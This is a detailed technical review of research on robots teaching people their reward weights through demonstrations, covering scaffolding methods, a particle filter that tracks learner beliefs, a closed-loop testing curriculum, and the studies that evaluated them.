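A lesson about a single feature wouldn't work, because behavior reveals only the ratios between weights. When a clean route and a muddy route are equally long, the robot's choice shows that mud is bad but not how bad. To learn that, the viewer has to see the robot choose between mud and something else it avoids, such as extra distance.

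To hide a feature, the program leaves out every demonstration whose constraints involve that feature. With the features in the order mud, recharge, action, the short detour gives $(-1, 0, 2)$. The middle entry is zero, so this demonstration stays in the pool while recharging is hidden. If the robot instead drove through mud to reach a charger, and the trip added no actions, that would give $(1, 1, 0)$, and the program would leave the demonstration out while either mud or recharging was hidden.

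To decide the order in which to hide features, the program lists the constraints from every possible demonstration, using one-action deviations, and counts how many have a nonzero entry for each feature. It hides the features with the lowest counts first. Actions appear in a great many constraints, which makes them useful for comparison early on, so the program hides them last. At each stage, it runs counterfactual scaffolding on the remaining demonstrations until none of them adds anything, then carries the learner's estimated beliefs over to the next stage.

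(The general procedure for three features also has a stage that hides actions and compares mud directly with recharging. Lee leaves it out when describing the delivery lesson. Almost any path shows that wasted moves reduce the reward, so hiding actions probably leaves little to demonstrate.)

The number of stages grows quickly. Each of $k$ features is either visible or hidden, which gives $2^k$ combinations. One combination shows no features and $k$ of them show only one, so the number of usable stages is

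$$2^k - k - 1.$$

That is 4 stages for three features, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. Many might be empty, but the program would still have to check each one. Lee acknowledges that the method scales exponentially and leaves a more efficient one to future work. One shortcut would be to compare each of the other features only with actions, which takes nine stages for ten features. In principle, these comparisons, if exact, would determine all the ratios, but the learner would never see the robot trade mud against recharging.

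The search over demonstrations also takes a lot of computation. If the delivery task again offered 25,600 demonstrations, a sample of just ten beliefs would require predicting 256,000 paths before choosing each one. The researchers could run this search because their grids were small.

### A test can get harder as people learn

The 2021 study gave each test map one difficulty for everybody, based on how many weights would produce the robot's path. Lee and colleagues replaced this with a measure that depends on the learner. It takes the weights the learner might hold and finds what share of them would give the right answer. The smaller the share, the harder the test. (To decide which weights give the right answer, the program combines the constraints from one-action deviations with those from the learner's expected paths.)

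On a test map that poses the same choice as the long-detour scene, the correct prediction is that the robot will drive through the mud. About 92 percent of a newcomer's possible weights lead to that prediction. The figure falls to 47 percent after the newcomer sees the short detour, because most of the remaining weights penalize mud too heavily. It then rises to 100 percent after a demonstration in the long-detour scene. A single helpful demonstration can therefore make a question harder for a while, and a fixed measure of difficulty would not reflect this.

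The study ranked the tests for one imaginary learner rather than for each participant. This learner had finished the lesson knowing only whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. The program computed the share for every map, sorted the maps into five groups and drew easy, medium and hard tests from the first, third and fifth.

This imaginary learner knows only the signs of the weights, unlike someone who has watched the demonstrations. Of the weights consistent with those signs, 84 percent give the right answer on a map like the long detour, and 30 percent do on a map like the short one. This ranks the short detour as the harder question, though anyone who had just watched the robot drive around a patch of mud would probably find it easy.

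### Four lessons with the same information

The researchers recruited 216 people online and put 54 in each of four groups. Two groups saw demonstrations chosen by counterfactual scaffolding, and the other two saw demonstrations chosen by the baseline, the 2021 algorithm. One group in each pair also had feature scaffolding.

Everyone learned three tasks, in which colored shapes again stood for the objects. The delivery task now had a charger, and a new task had the robot cross two kinds of tile. The lessons for these two tasks had five demonstrations each. Lee's thesis gives the penalties for the tiles as 6.5 and 5.25 actions. A detour always adds an even number of actions, so the robot will take up to six extra actions to avoid the first kind of tile and up to four to avoid the second. In the skateboard task, each action carries a smaller penalty while the robot has the skateboard or is on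 a marked path. That lesson had seven demonstrations because its trade-offs were finer.

Participants could now rewatch earlier demonstrations. For each task, they then drew the robot's path on six new maps, two at each level of difficulty, and the researchers marked each path right or wrong.

Within each task, all four lessons had the same number of demonstrations and left the same area of the sphere. A perfect reasoner would have learned the same amount from any of them, so differences between the groups should come from how the lessons presented the information.

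Without feature scaffolding, the counterfactual method would have finished the delivery and skateboard lessons in fewer demonstrations than the other groups saw. To match the lessons, the researchers made it choose demonstrations with 70 percent of the largest gain for those two, rather than the best ones.

As expected, people did worse on harder tests. They got 86 percent of the easy ones right, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones, and every difference was significant ($p < 0.001$). They were also less confident on harder tests, with a correlation of −0.36 between difficulty and confidence.

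These results support using the measure to sort questions, but they don't show that it is better than the simpler one. In the 2021 study, the simpler measure had a slightly wider spread, from 89 to 36 percent, and its correlation with confidence was −0.40. The two studies used different tasks and tests, and neither compared the measures on the same questions. The main reason to want a belief-based measure is to identify which questions a particular person would find hard, and the 2022 study didn't check whether its measure could do this.

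### Better on hard tests, worse on easy ones

Averaged over all the tests, counterfactual scaffolding made no detectable difference ($p = 0.49$), but people taught with it did better on hard tests and worse on easy ones. They got 44 percent right on hard tests, compared with 37 percent for the baseline ($p = 0.048$), and 83 percent right on easy tests, compared with 90 percent ($p = 0.002$).

The gain on hard tests is the weaker result. Before the analysis, the researchers removed four people whose scores were far below everyone else's. The reported group sizes, 104 for counterfactual scaffolding and 108 for the baseline, show that all four had been taught with scaffolding. If those four had got every hard test wrong, including them would have lowered the 44 percent only to about 42, but the result had barely reached significance. Including them would also have made the loss on easy tests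 larger.

Lee later analyzed the tasks separately and found that both effects came from the skateboard task. On its hard tests, learners taught with counterfactual scaffolding got 49 percent correct, against 27 percent for the baseline ($p < 0.001$). On its easy tests, they got 59 percent correct, against 77 percent for the baseline ($p = 0.006$). Because the three tasks are weighted equally, the 22-point difference on hard tests adds about 7 points to the overall average. That is the whole overall gain on hard tests, so the delivery and tiles tasks together contributed roughly nothing to it.

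Lee suggests that the skateboard task differs because it requires planning the whole route. In the delivery task, a person can deal with each patch of mud as it comes up. Whether a skateboard is worth fetching depends on how far away it is and how far the robot must travel afterward. A lesson that shows exactly where the best choice changes may help more in such a task, but one task is weak evidence for a general rule about which tasks benefit.

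People taught with counterfactual scaffolding also reported more mental effort ($p = 0.03$). They watched each demonstration slightly more often (1.23 times on average, against 1.15) and spent about a fifth longer on each test. Lee and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because counterfactual scaffolding is designed to find conflicts with the learner's current understanding, and the education researcher Brian Reiser has argued that teachers should sometimes confront students with such conflicts.

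The 2022 study describes the extra effort as a trade-off for better performance on hard tests, but the separate analysis of each task makes that doubtful. Reported effort rose significantly only in the tiles task, where it averaged 2.32 on a five-point scale against 2.02 for the baseline ($p = 0.042$), and scores there didn't improve significantly. In the skateboard task, scores changed but reported effort didn't change significantly.

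### What hiding features did

Feature scaffolding had no significant effect of its own on test scores ($p = 0.18$), and the researchers found no sign that its effect depended on test difficulty or on the task. It didn't make the demonstrations seem more informative or less tiring either. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for anyone to benefit from seeing them two at a time.

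The four groups' separate scores look less like a null result:

| Lesson | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, with feature scaffolding | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Counterfactual, without | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Baseline, with feature scaffolding | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Baseline, without | 91% | 39% | 67% |

On easy tests, the group with counterfactual scaffolding alone did significantly worse than each of the other three. Feature scaffolding was associated with a 16-point improvement for people taught by the counterfactual method and a 3-point drop for people taught by the baseline. A test for an overall effect averages these figures with those from the medium and hard tests, where the differences were smaller and didn't all favor feature scaffolding, so it could easily miss a benefit confined to one kind of lesson.

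The table also shows that the loss on easy tests came from the lesson that took large steps from the beginning, with all the features included. The 83 percent reported for counterfactual scaffolding is the average of two groups. People who had both methods scored 91 percent, as high as any group, and people who had counterfactual scaffolding alone scored 75 percent.

This makes sense given how the algorithm works. Without feature scaffolding, the algorithm can start with a demonstration that constrains several weights at once, and it then assumes the learner has learned all of those constraints. With scaffolding, the first demonstrations can involve only two features, no matter how large a step the algorithm would otherwise take. Because scaffolding already makes the lesson start gently, a method that has no effect with it could still help without it.

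The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern, which is one reason to be cautious about it. Comparing the two counterfactual groups also doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden features, because one group saw demonstrations with 70 percent of the largest gain in two of the three tasks. That adjustment should have made the lesson gentler, so it probably didn't cause the low score. Across all tests, the four groups didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.12$). The averages imply that the group with both methods got about 68 percent of the medium tests right, slightly less than the other groups.

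The effort ratings don't fit the explanation well either. People who had both methods gave a median rating of 3 out of 5 for mental effort, and the other three groups gave 2, even though hiding features should have made the lesson easier to follow. Lee and colleagues wonder whether the extra effort went along with the group's slightly higher scores overall and on hard tests, though those differences weren't significant.

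Their suggestion about the number of features has not been tested. A reward with eight or ten features would test feature scaffolding more fairly, but the algorithm becomes impractical with that many. Lee notes that people struggle to reason about relationships among more than three variables at once, and proposes grouping related features so that a teacher can explain a few broad ones.

### Moving on too soon

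The easy tests depended on information from the earlier demonstrations and the hard tests on information from the later ones, according to Lee's thesis. Counterfactual scaffolding therefore left people better at the late material and worse at the early material. (The thesis reverses this pattern at one point, in the opening of its next chapter, but its own figures and its closing discussion have it this way round.)

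An IRL learner shouldn't behave like this, because beliefs accurate enough for the hard tests should make the easy ones simple. Lee suggests that some participants were copying again, and that the later demonstrations were fresher in their minds.

As another explanation, the researchers wondered in the 2022 paper whether the first few demonstrations had differed too much from what people expected. In 2024, Lee and colleagues wrote that the curriculum had perhaps moved past the early concepts too quickly, without testing people and giving more instruction to those who needed it. The scores of the four groups fit the idea that the pace was too fast, since the loss on easy tests appeared where the early steps were largest. But the scores also suggest that feature scaffolding had already solved much of the problem for the average learner, without any tests.

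The 2022 study's method couldn't solve the problem for a person who differed from the average. A fixed lesson chooses each demonstration on the assumption that the viewer has understood all the earlier ones. Someone who misses the first point about mud will have different expectations from the modeled learner for the rest of the lesson, so the program will correct beliefs that this person doesn't hold.

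The group kept both kinds of scaffolding to divide the material into lessons, and Narayan later used them to build a fixed curriculum too. For the 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues put tests between the lessons. The tests required a different model of the learner, because a wrong answer may show that the learner's belief lies in a part of the sphere that exact IRL has already discarded.

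## Tracking the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, 2023 to 2024

Suppose a learner watches the robot make the two-action detour around mud. An exact IRL model then keeps only the beliefs in which crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two actions. On a test with the same choice, the learner sends the robot straight through the mud, which is consistent only with beliefs that mud is no worse than two actions. Only beliefs that mud is exactly as bad as two actions satisfy both constraints. These beliefs form a curve with no area on the sphere, so the teaching program has almost nothing left from which to predict what the learner expects next.

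In 2023, Lee and colleagues dropped exact IRL, citing this problem and the fact that people's inferences tend to be approximate. They replaced it with a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about what the learner believes. New evidence makes each guess more or less likely but never rules any out completely.

### Two kinds of evidence

Each guess, or particle, is one point on the sphere of possible reward weights. The filter gives more likely guesses a larger share of the estimate. It initially assumes that the learner thinks actions reduce the reward.

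When the robot gives a demonstration, the program compares its path with the paths the learner might have expected and turns each difference into a constraint, as in the 2022 study. These constraints represent what the learner should have learned. A wrong test answer gives a single constraint, which represents what the learner showed. If the learner holds the weights $\mathbf{x}$ and planned well, the path they drew must score at least as well under $\mathbf{x}$ as the robot's path does:

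$$\mathbf{x}^\top(\mu_{\text{learner}} - \mu_{\text{robot}}) \ge 0.$$

For the learner who drove through the mud, the difference in counts is $(1, 0, -2)$, the negative of the demonstration's $(-1, 0, 2)$.

A learner presumably prefers their path to every alternative, so a wrong answer could supply more constraints than the single comparison with the robot's path. Using only that comparison loses some information, but it also limits the damage when the learner has simply miscounted the squares.

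For each new constraint, the 2024 version by Lee and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. Multiply each particle's share by a factor that depends on which side of the constraint the particle is on.
2. Add up the results. If the total is below a threshold, the evidence contradicts nearly the whole estimate, so reset the filter.
3. Rescale the shares so that they add up to one.
4. Check whether a few particles now hold most of the estimate. If so, draw a new set of particles.

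(The printed pseudocode carries the shares from one round to the next without rescaling them. Step 2 makes sense only if each round starts from rescaled shares, because otherwise the total would change with every update, however unsurprising the evidence.)

### The update rule

Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the constraint's difference in counts, scaled to length one. The product $\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}$ is positive for beliefs that agree with the constraint and negative for beliefs that conflict with it. Step 1 is then

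$$\text{new share} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x} \ge 0,\\[2pt] e^{2\,\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}} & \text{if } \mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x} < 0. \end{cases}$$

The rule treats all beliefs on the consistent side equally, because any of them could explain the behavior. It discounts beliefs on the other side using a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. The distribution peaks in the middle of the consistent side, and the rule uses only its tail beyond the boundary.

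The 2 in the exponent is the curve's concentration, $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ were zero, the evidence would have no effect, while a very large $\kappa$ would bring back exact IRL. Lee, Simmons and Admoni chose 2 because it seemed to give the right balance of signal and noise in practice (*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*).

The formula printed in the 2024 paper seems to be off by a factor of two. It gives the two parts of the curve as

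$$\frac{1}{2\pi c_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c_2\,\kappa\,e^{\kappa\,\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}}}{2\pi c_1\,(e^{\kappa}-e^{-\kappa})},$$

where $c_2$ should make them meet at the boundary. The paper sets $c_2$ to $1/(4\pi)$ divided by the height of the von Mises-Fisher curve at the boundary. That height is $\kappa / \big(2\pi(e^{\kappa}-e^{-\kappa})\big)$, so

$$c_2 = \frac{e^{\kappa}-e^{-\kappa}}{2\kappa},$$

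and the second part simplifies to $e^{\kappa\,\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}}/(4\pi c_1)$. At the boundary, where the exponent is zero, this equals $1/(4\pi c_1)$, which is half the height of the first part. Replacing $2\pi$ with $4\pi$ in the first part makes the two meet, as Lee and colleagues intended. The constant $c_1$ then cancels out in step 3, leaving the rule above. (The printed $c_1$ also seems to be upside down, which would matter only for the total in step 2.)

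For the short detour, $\mathbf{m} = (-1, 0, 2)/\sqrt{5}$. The table shows how much of its share a particle keeps after this one constraint, relative to a belief consistent with it.

| Belief (mud, recharge, action), before scaling to length one | $\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, 3.5, −1), the robot's true weights | 0.09 | 100% |
| (−1.9, 2, −1) | −0.02 | 97% |
| (−1, 5, −1) | −0.09 | 84% |
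| (−1, 1, −1) | −0.26 | 60% |
| (1, 0, −2), the most opposed belief | −0.89 × $\sqrt{5}/2$ = −1 | 14% |

The last belief, that the robot likes mud, points in exactly the opposite direction to $\mathbf{m}$, so its product is −1, the lowest possible. If the study's code used the printed constants, the inconsistent beliefs would keep half as much, and the bottom two figures would be 30 and 7 percent.

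The exponent also reflects how bad the robot's path would look to someone who held a given belief. Someone who believes $(-1, 1, -1)$, for example, thinks the detour wastes two actions to avoid a penalty worth only one action. A belief loses more of its share as this gap grows.

### What the soft rule buys and costs

The soft rule handles contradictory evidence. If a demonstration and a wrong answer give opposite constraints, each belief is on the wrong side of only one of them, and its share is multiplied by $e^{-2|\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{x}|}$. Beliefs near the boundary lose the least, so the estimate shifts toward the belief that mud is about as bad as two actions. This is a reasonable guess about a person who has just seen the detour and then ignored it.

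Repeating a demonstration also has an effect, which it didn't under exact IRL. The relative share of the belief $(-1, 1, -1)$ falls to 60 percent of its initial value after one demonstration of the short detour, 36 percent after two and 8 percent after five.

The drawback is that the estimate changes slowly. If the particles start out evenly distributed over the half of the sphere where actions reduce the reward, about 15 percent of them penalize mud at least as much as two actions. After one constraint from the short detour, those particles hold about 31 percent of the weight, whereas exact IRL would give them all of it. If the learner then gets the same choice wrong on a test, their share drops back to about 25 percent. The program's estimates would therefore be similar for a person who understood the detour at once and a person who didn't.

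Wrong answers about close decisions have especially little effect. After one demonstration of the short detour and one wrong answer about the same choice, the robot's true weights keep 83 percent of their relative share, and the mistaken belief $(-1, 1, -1)$ keeps 60 percent. The true weights are still ahead, even though they predict the opposite of what the learner drew. It would take three wrong answers, with no teaching in between, for the mistaken belief to overtake them.

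The rule also measures distance on the sphere, which doesn't always match the mistakes a person would make. Someone who thinks the penalty for mud equals 1.9 actions would wrongly cross a patch every time going around it takes two extra actions, but the second belief in the table keeps 97 percent of its share. The third and fourth beliefs both wrongly set the mud penalty at one action. The third keeps more of its share only because it assigns a higher reward to recharging, although the map has no charger.

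The particle filter uses the same curve, with the same concentration, for a demonstration and a wrong answer. The learner actually gave the wrong answer, but the program only assumes that they learned from the demonstration. Because a demonstration can produce several constraints and a wrong answer produces only one, this assumed learning can affect the estimate of the learner's beliefs more than the answer they gave.

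### Resampling and resetting

After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all of the estimate while the rest contribute almost nothing. The program checks for this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i (\text{share}_i)^2}.$$

The effective size is $N$ when $N$ particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. After one update with a concentration of 2, a filter covering the whole sphere evenly would keep about 82 percent of its effective size.

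When $n_{\text{eff}}$ falls below a threshold, the program draws new particles from the old ones in proportion to their shares, so likely beliefs get several copies and unlikely ones tend to disappear. It adds a little random noise to the copies so that they aren't all at the same point. A method called KLD-resampling adjusts the number of particles to keep the estimated error below a set limit, which generally means using more for a wide range of beliefs and fewer for a narrow one.

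Resampling too often would crowd the particles into one small region, and the filter would then struggle to follow a learner whose beliefs lay outside it. The program therefore waits for the threshold before resampling.

Sometimes an answer conflicts with almost every particle. Reweighting can't help much in that case, because few particles are near the learner's apparent belief. Lee and colleagues borrowed a solution from robot localization, where engineers have to deal with a "kidnapped" robot that someone has moved without its sensors registering the change. When the total in step 2 falls below its threshold, the program spreads a set number of particles evenly over the half of the sphere that agrees with the answer. It uses KLD-resampling to calculate how many particles it needs to represent the new situation, then draws that many from the update curve for the answer and adds them to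 the filter.

Larger mistakes trigger a reset more easily. Suppose all the particles sit on the robot's true weights, so the program assigns full probability to the learner having understood everything. If the learner then misjudges a two-action detour, the total in step 2 falls only to 83 percent, but if they drive through mud when a clean route is just as short, it falls to 28 percent. The size of the drop depends on the regret of the answer divided by the length of the difference in counts. The reset therefore responds mainly to large errors, which also matter most for regret, and a learner who keeps getting close decisions wrong may never trigger one.

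### Predicting what the learner expects

The program uses the estimate to work out which paths the learner might expect on a new map. It plans paths for only 25 particles that are far apart, because many particles are near one another and would give the same path.

It first copies the filter and draws a set of candidates from the copy in proportion to their shares. Then it chooses beliefs from this set one at a time, always taking the candidate farthest from those already chosen. This guarantees that the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen belief is at most twice the smallest that any choice of 25 beliefs could give.

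Spreading the sample out reduces the risk of missing an uncommon expectation. For a newcomer, 25 random draws would miss the four-action detour around mud about one time in eight. But a lone particle at the edge of the estimate can count as much as a dense cluster in the middle, so the 25 beliefs show the range of what a learner might expect but not how likely each expectation is.

Planning paths for 25 beliefs on every possible map would still be slow during a live lesson, so Lee and colleagues did the planning in advance. They sampled 2,500 beliefs from the sphere and computed the best policy for each. During the lesson, the program matches each particle to the nearest of these beliefs and looks up what the robot would do.

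This introduces some rounding error. If the 2,500 beliefs are evenly spaced, each covers a patch about four degrees across. The robot's true weights are about three degrees from the boundary where the penalty for mud equals that of four actions, so a particle near that boundary could get a policy from the wrong side.

The program uses the filter mainly to help choose remedial material after a mistake. It still chooses the first demonstrations in each lesson by assuming an exact IRL learner, according to a footnote in the 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues.

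### Fixed candidates and knowledge tracing

Huang and colleagues had also used Bayesian updates in their driving study, but with a fixed set of candidate weights. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model is sensitive to the initial choice of candidates. The candidates in their particle filter can change, because resampling adds noise and a reset adds new particles.

The two models also differ in how they discount a belief. The version that worked best for Huang and colleagues measured the physical distance between paths and dropped any candidate belief for which that distance exceeded a tolerance. The filter compares how two paths score under the learner's presumed weights. No experiment has compared the two models on the same learners, so it isn't clear which better describes how people draw conclusions from a robot's behavior.

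Tutoring software has a similar problem. It has to infer what a student knows from right and wrong answers, and it usually does this with knowledge tracing. In the classic version, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994, the program keeps a probability that the student has mastered each skill. It allows for slips, in which a student who knows the skill answers wrongly, and for lucky guesses.

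Knowledge tracing is simpler and models slips explicitly, whereas the particle filter can account for them only through its soft discount. But the classic version of knowledge tracing treats each skill separately, as either known or unknown. The filter tracks beliefs about all the reward weights together, so an answer about mud can change the program's prediction for a map with both mud and a charger. It can also predict which wrong path a learner is likely to draw, not just whether they will get the question wrong.

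Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, combined the two approaches. Their program keeps a probability for each of a fixed list of policies the person might expect the robot to follow. It also estimates $p_c$, the chance that the person understands any given example. After an example, the new estimate is

$$p_c \times (\text{belief if understood}) + (1 - p_c) \times (\text{belief before}).$$

The value of $p_c$ starts at 0.5 and then becomes the fraction of quiz questions the person has answered correctly so far. For someone who has answered nine out of twelve correctly, it is 0.75. The program therefore predicts that a stronger student will learn more from each example. The particle filter uses a concentration of 2 regardless of how well the person has done.

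### Checking the estimate against people

Lee and colleagues haven't shown that the filter's estimate matches what individual learners believe. Their 2024 experiment compared whole teaching methods, so the extra practice and corrections could produce a good result even if the estimate were poor. A direct check would use the filter to predict each person's next test answer and compare its accuracy with, for example, always predicting the most common answer for that map.

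Two later studies reused the filter, but neither ran this check. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Understanding Robot Minds*. They fitted the update curve to data from people in the group's earlier work so that their simulated students would learn at realistic speeds. They fitted the fraction of the curve that lies on the consistent side of a constraint. This fraction averaged 0.703 for learners they classed as novices and 0.809 for proficient ones.

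With a concentration of 2 and the two parts meeting at the boundary, this fraction is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - e^{-2})/2} \approx 0.698,$$

almost exactly the figure for novices. Matching the proficient learners would take a concentration of about 4.2. This suggests that 2 is a sensible setting for slower learners and too cautious for faster ones. But the fit assumed that people learn in the way the filter describes and only asked how quickly, so it can't show that the description is right. Jayaraman and colleagues then tested their teaching methods on simulated students that used the same kind of filter, and left tests with people to future work.

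Narayan used the filter only to prepare a fixed curriculum. The study asked people to explain their answers, and many talked about costs and trade-offs, as IRL assumes. This supports IRL's account of how people generally reason about the robot, but it doesn't show whether the program had the right weights for any one person.

Qian and colleagues came closest to a direct test, though they used their own method. They described a robot's goals to 33 people recruited online, to give each person a known belief about what it would do. They then used a program to estimate that belief from three quizzes of four questions each. In a rescue task with 24 candidate policies, the program picked the right one for 12 people. For another 7, it picked one that agreed with the right policy in about 96 percent of situations. In a navigation task with 32 candidates, it picked the right policy for only 2 people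 and the policy most similar to the right one for 12 more. Random guessing would have been right for about one person in either task.

The same program had recovered the beliefs of simulated users well after about three quizzes. Real people's beliefs were harder to recover, partly because people didn't always answer according to the description. On average, they got 9.09 of the 12 questions right in the rescue task and 5.97 in the navigation task. Some may not have been paying attention, and others may have understood the goal without being able to work out each move. When the program's estimate differed from the belief the researchers had tried to give someone, the estimate may have been wrong, or the person may have held a different belief.

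Qian and colleagues considered asking people directly about their beliefs, but thought that people often understand too little about a robot to put those beliefs into words, and that the words would be hard to turn into probabilities. Predicting people's next answers avoids both problems. Lee and colleagues have published the code and data from their 2024 study, so other researchers could try this without recruiting anyone new.

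## Lessons, tests and remedial demonstrations: how the loop runs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues published a teaching loop. After each lesson, the learner predicts the robot's path on a new map, and the loop then reteaches whatever the learner got wrong. Lee and colleagues used a slightly revised version in their 2024 experiment.

### The procedure

Before the session starts, the teaching program uses the two kinds of scaffolding from the 2022 study to put the knowledge components in order, then groups related ones into lessons. The delivery robot's first lesson, for example, covers only mud and actions. Each lesson then runs as follows:

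1. The robot gives a few demonstrations, each of which adds one new knowledge component where possible.
2. The learner takes diagnostic tests on the knowledge components in the lesson.
3. If every answer is right, the program starts the next lesson.
4. For each wrong answer, the program shows the learner the right path and works out which knowledge component they missed.
5. The robot gives one remedial demonstration of that component, and the learner takes one remedial test on it.
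6. If the learner gets the remedial test wrong, the program shows the right path and sets another remedial test, with no further demonstrations. It repeats this step until the learner answers correctly.
7. When the learner has made up for every missed diagnostic test in this way, the program starts the next lesson.

(The pseudocode in Lee's thesis runs steps 5 and 6 only once per lesson, however many diagnostic tests the learner missed. The text of the thesis and the supplementary material by Lee and colleagues both run them for each missed test.)

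Narayan, who reused this part of the loop, reports that in step 4 the learner sees the robot's path next to their own. A learner who answers correctly is simply told so and moves on.

The loop adapts only to the learner's mistakes. Someone who already knows how the robot treats mud still has to watch the mud demonstrations, because they come before the first test.

### One learner and the mud lesson

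The mud lesson has two knowledge components: the penalty for mud is at least that of two actions, and at most that of four. The session below follows the outline of an example by Lee and colleagues.

The robot first makes a two-action detour around one patch of mud. It then drives straight through mud on a map where the way around would take four extra actions. The diagnostic test repeats the second choice on a map that looks different. The learner sends the robot the long way around, perhaps because they remember mainly that it avoids mud.

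The program compares the two paths. The learner's path has one mud penalty fewer than the robot's and four actions more, so a learner who planned well must believe that

$$-w_{\text{mud}} + 4\,w_{\text{action}} \ge 0,$$

which means that mud costs at least as much as four actions. The program shows the learner the direct path. The robot then demonstrates the same choice on a bare map, again driving through the mud. On the remedial test, the learner drives through the mud too, and the lesson ends.

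The table shows how the particle filter's estimate of a newcomer's beliefs changes at each step, giving the share of the estimate in each range of beliefs about the penalty for mud. The newcomer's beliefs start out evenly spread over the weights that penalize actions. The table assumes that each demonstration or answer gives one constraint and that the filter doesn't resample or reset.

| After | Less than 2 actions | 2 to 4 actions (correct) | More than 4 actions |
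|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the lesson | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Short detour | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Drive through the mud | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| Wrong answer: long detour | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Remedial demonstration | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Right answer on the remedial test | 58% | 23% | 19% |

The wrong answer changes the estimate more than either of the next two steps. It raises the share of beliefs that penalize mud too heavily, as it should, but it also raises the share in the correct range. This happens because the answer counts most against beliefs that penalize mud only slightly or even reward it, and the filter still held many of those.

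In the last row, a correct answer counts as the same kind of evidence as a demonstration. Lee and colleagues state the constraint only for wrong answers, but in an example in their supplementary material they treat a detour drawn on a test the same way as one the robot demonstrates.

By the end of the lesson, the filter gives only 23 percent of its weight to the correct range and still gives most of it to the belief that mud carries a small penalty. The program moves on anyway, because a correct answer ends the lesson whatever the filter's estimate is.

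### Finding what the learner missed

The missed knowledge component is the same comparison with the sign reversed. Subtracting the learner's counts from the robot's gives $(1, 0, -4)$ for mud, recharging and actions, which means that the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four actions. The robot's weights satisfy this constraint, but the learner's path suggests that the learner's weights don't.

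In this session, the learner missed a component that the lesson had just taught, but a learner can also miss one that the lesson didn't teach. Suppose the diagnostic map has a charger, and reaching it requires crossing a patch of mud and taking two extra actions. The robot ignores the charger, since 3.5 − 3 − 2 is negative. If the learner makes the trip, the missed component is that a recharge is worth at most as much as a patch of mud and two actions together, which the mud lesson didn't cover.

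Lee and colleagues accept this because they think the remedial material should address the learner's current misunderstanding. But the learner in this example would get a demonstration involving all three features before the lesson on recharging had begun, which feature scaffolding was supposed to prevent.

A slip can also lead the program to teach the wrong thing. If the learner knows the weights but wastes two moves, the difference is $(0, 0, -2)$, and the program infers that they didn't know each action reduces the reward. It then teaches them something they almost certainly knew. If the learner makes two separate mistakes on one map, the subtraction merges them into a single inequality that may not describe either mistake well.

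After identifying the component the learner missed, the program uses the filter to pick the demonstration that comes closest to conveying that component, given what the learner probably expects. It picks the remedial test in a similar way.

### Plain demonstrations and cluttered tests

The program chooses remedial demonstrations that are as visually simple as possible, which for the delivery robot means few patches of mud. Its tests, by contrast, look different from the demonstrations and contain objects that don't affect the best path.

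The argument for plain demonstrations comes from research on explanation. People tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes, and an explanation can do harm if it leads them to see a false pattern. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons give the example of extra mud outside the robot's path, which may distract viewers or lead them to think it influenced the route. Participants in that study scored better on hard tests with clearer scenes, which gives some support for plain demonstrations. However, the clearer scenes were also more alike, so the benefit can't be attributed to plainness alone.

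Tests check whether a learner can work out which objects matter and apply the trade-off on an unfamiliar map. If the test map looked like the demonstration, the learner could pass by copying the path they had just seen. Course designers face a similar problem when students repeat the same questions until they pass. *Beyond Repetition* (2024) describes a course that used several different questions for each knowledge component, in the hope that students would learn to generalize.

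There is less evidence for using clutter. The 2024 paper cites the 2022 study to support it, but that study discusses only how to make demonstrations simple and similar. Clutter also makes wrong answers harder to interpret, because a learner who knows the correct weights may overlook a route on a crowded map.

### What memory research says about tests

Lee and colleagues justify the tests partly by the testing effect, the finding that people often remember material better after taking a test on it than after studying it again. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) is the standard demonstration. In its first experiment, students read a short prose passage, then either read it again or wrote down what they remembered. In the second, students spent each of four periods either reading the passage or recalling it. Nobody got feedback on the recall tests. The table shows how much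 of the passage students recalled on a final test.

| Practice | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Read four times | 83% | – | 40% |
| Read three times, recalled once | 78% | – | 56% |
| Read once, recalled three times | 71% | – | 61% |

Students who had read the passage once and recalled it three times remembered about 50% more after a week than students who had read it four times. After five minutes, however, the students who had only reread it remembered more. Rereading also made students more confident that they would remember the passage.

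The 2024 experiment tested people right after the teaching. On an immediate test, Roediger and Karpicke's students did better if they had reread the material than if they had taken a practice test. The testing effect they found therefore gives little reason to expect the loop to help on an immediate test. If the loop does help, the more likely causes are the corrections and remedial demonstrations, which Roediger and Karpicke's students didn't get.

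In a review, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) distinguish a test's direct effect on memory from its indirect effects, such as changes in how a student studies afterward. The loop relies heavily on an indirect effect, since the program uses wrong answers to choose what to teach next.

The switch to tests alone in step 6 is harder to justify. In 2023, Lee and colleagues based it on the expertise reversal effect, in which people who know more about a subject gain more from further testing than from further instruction. But the learners who reach step 6 have just failed two tests in a row, so they probably know the least. The 2024 paper omits this argument and cites only the testing effect.

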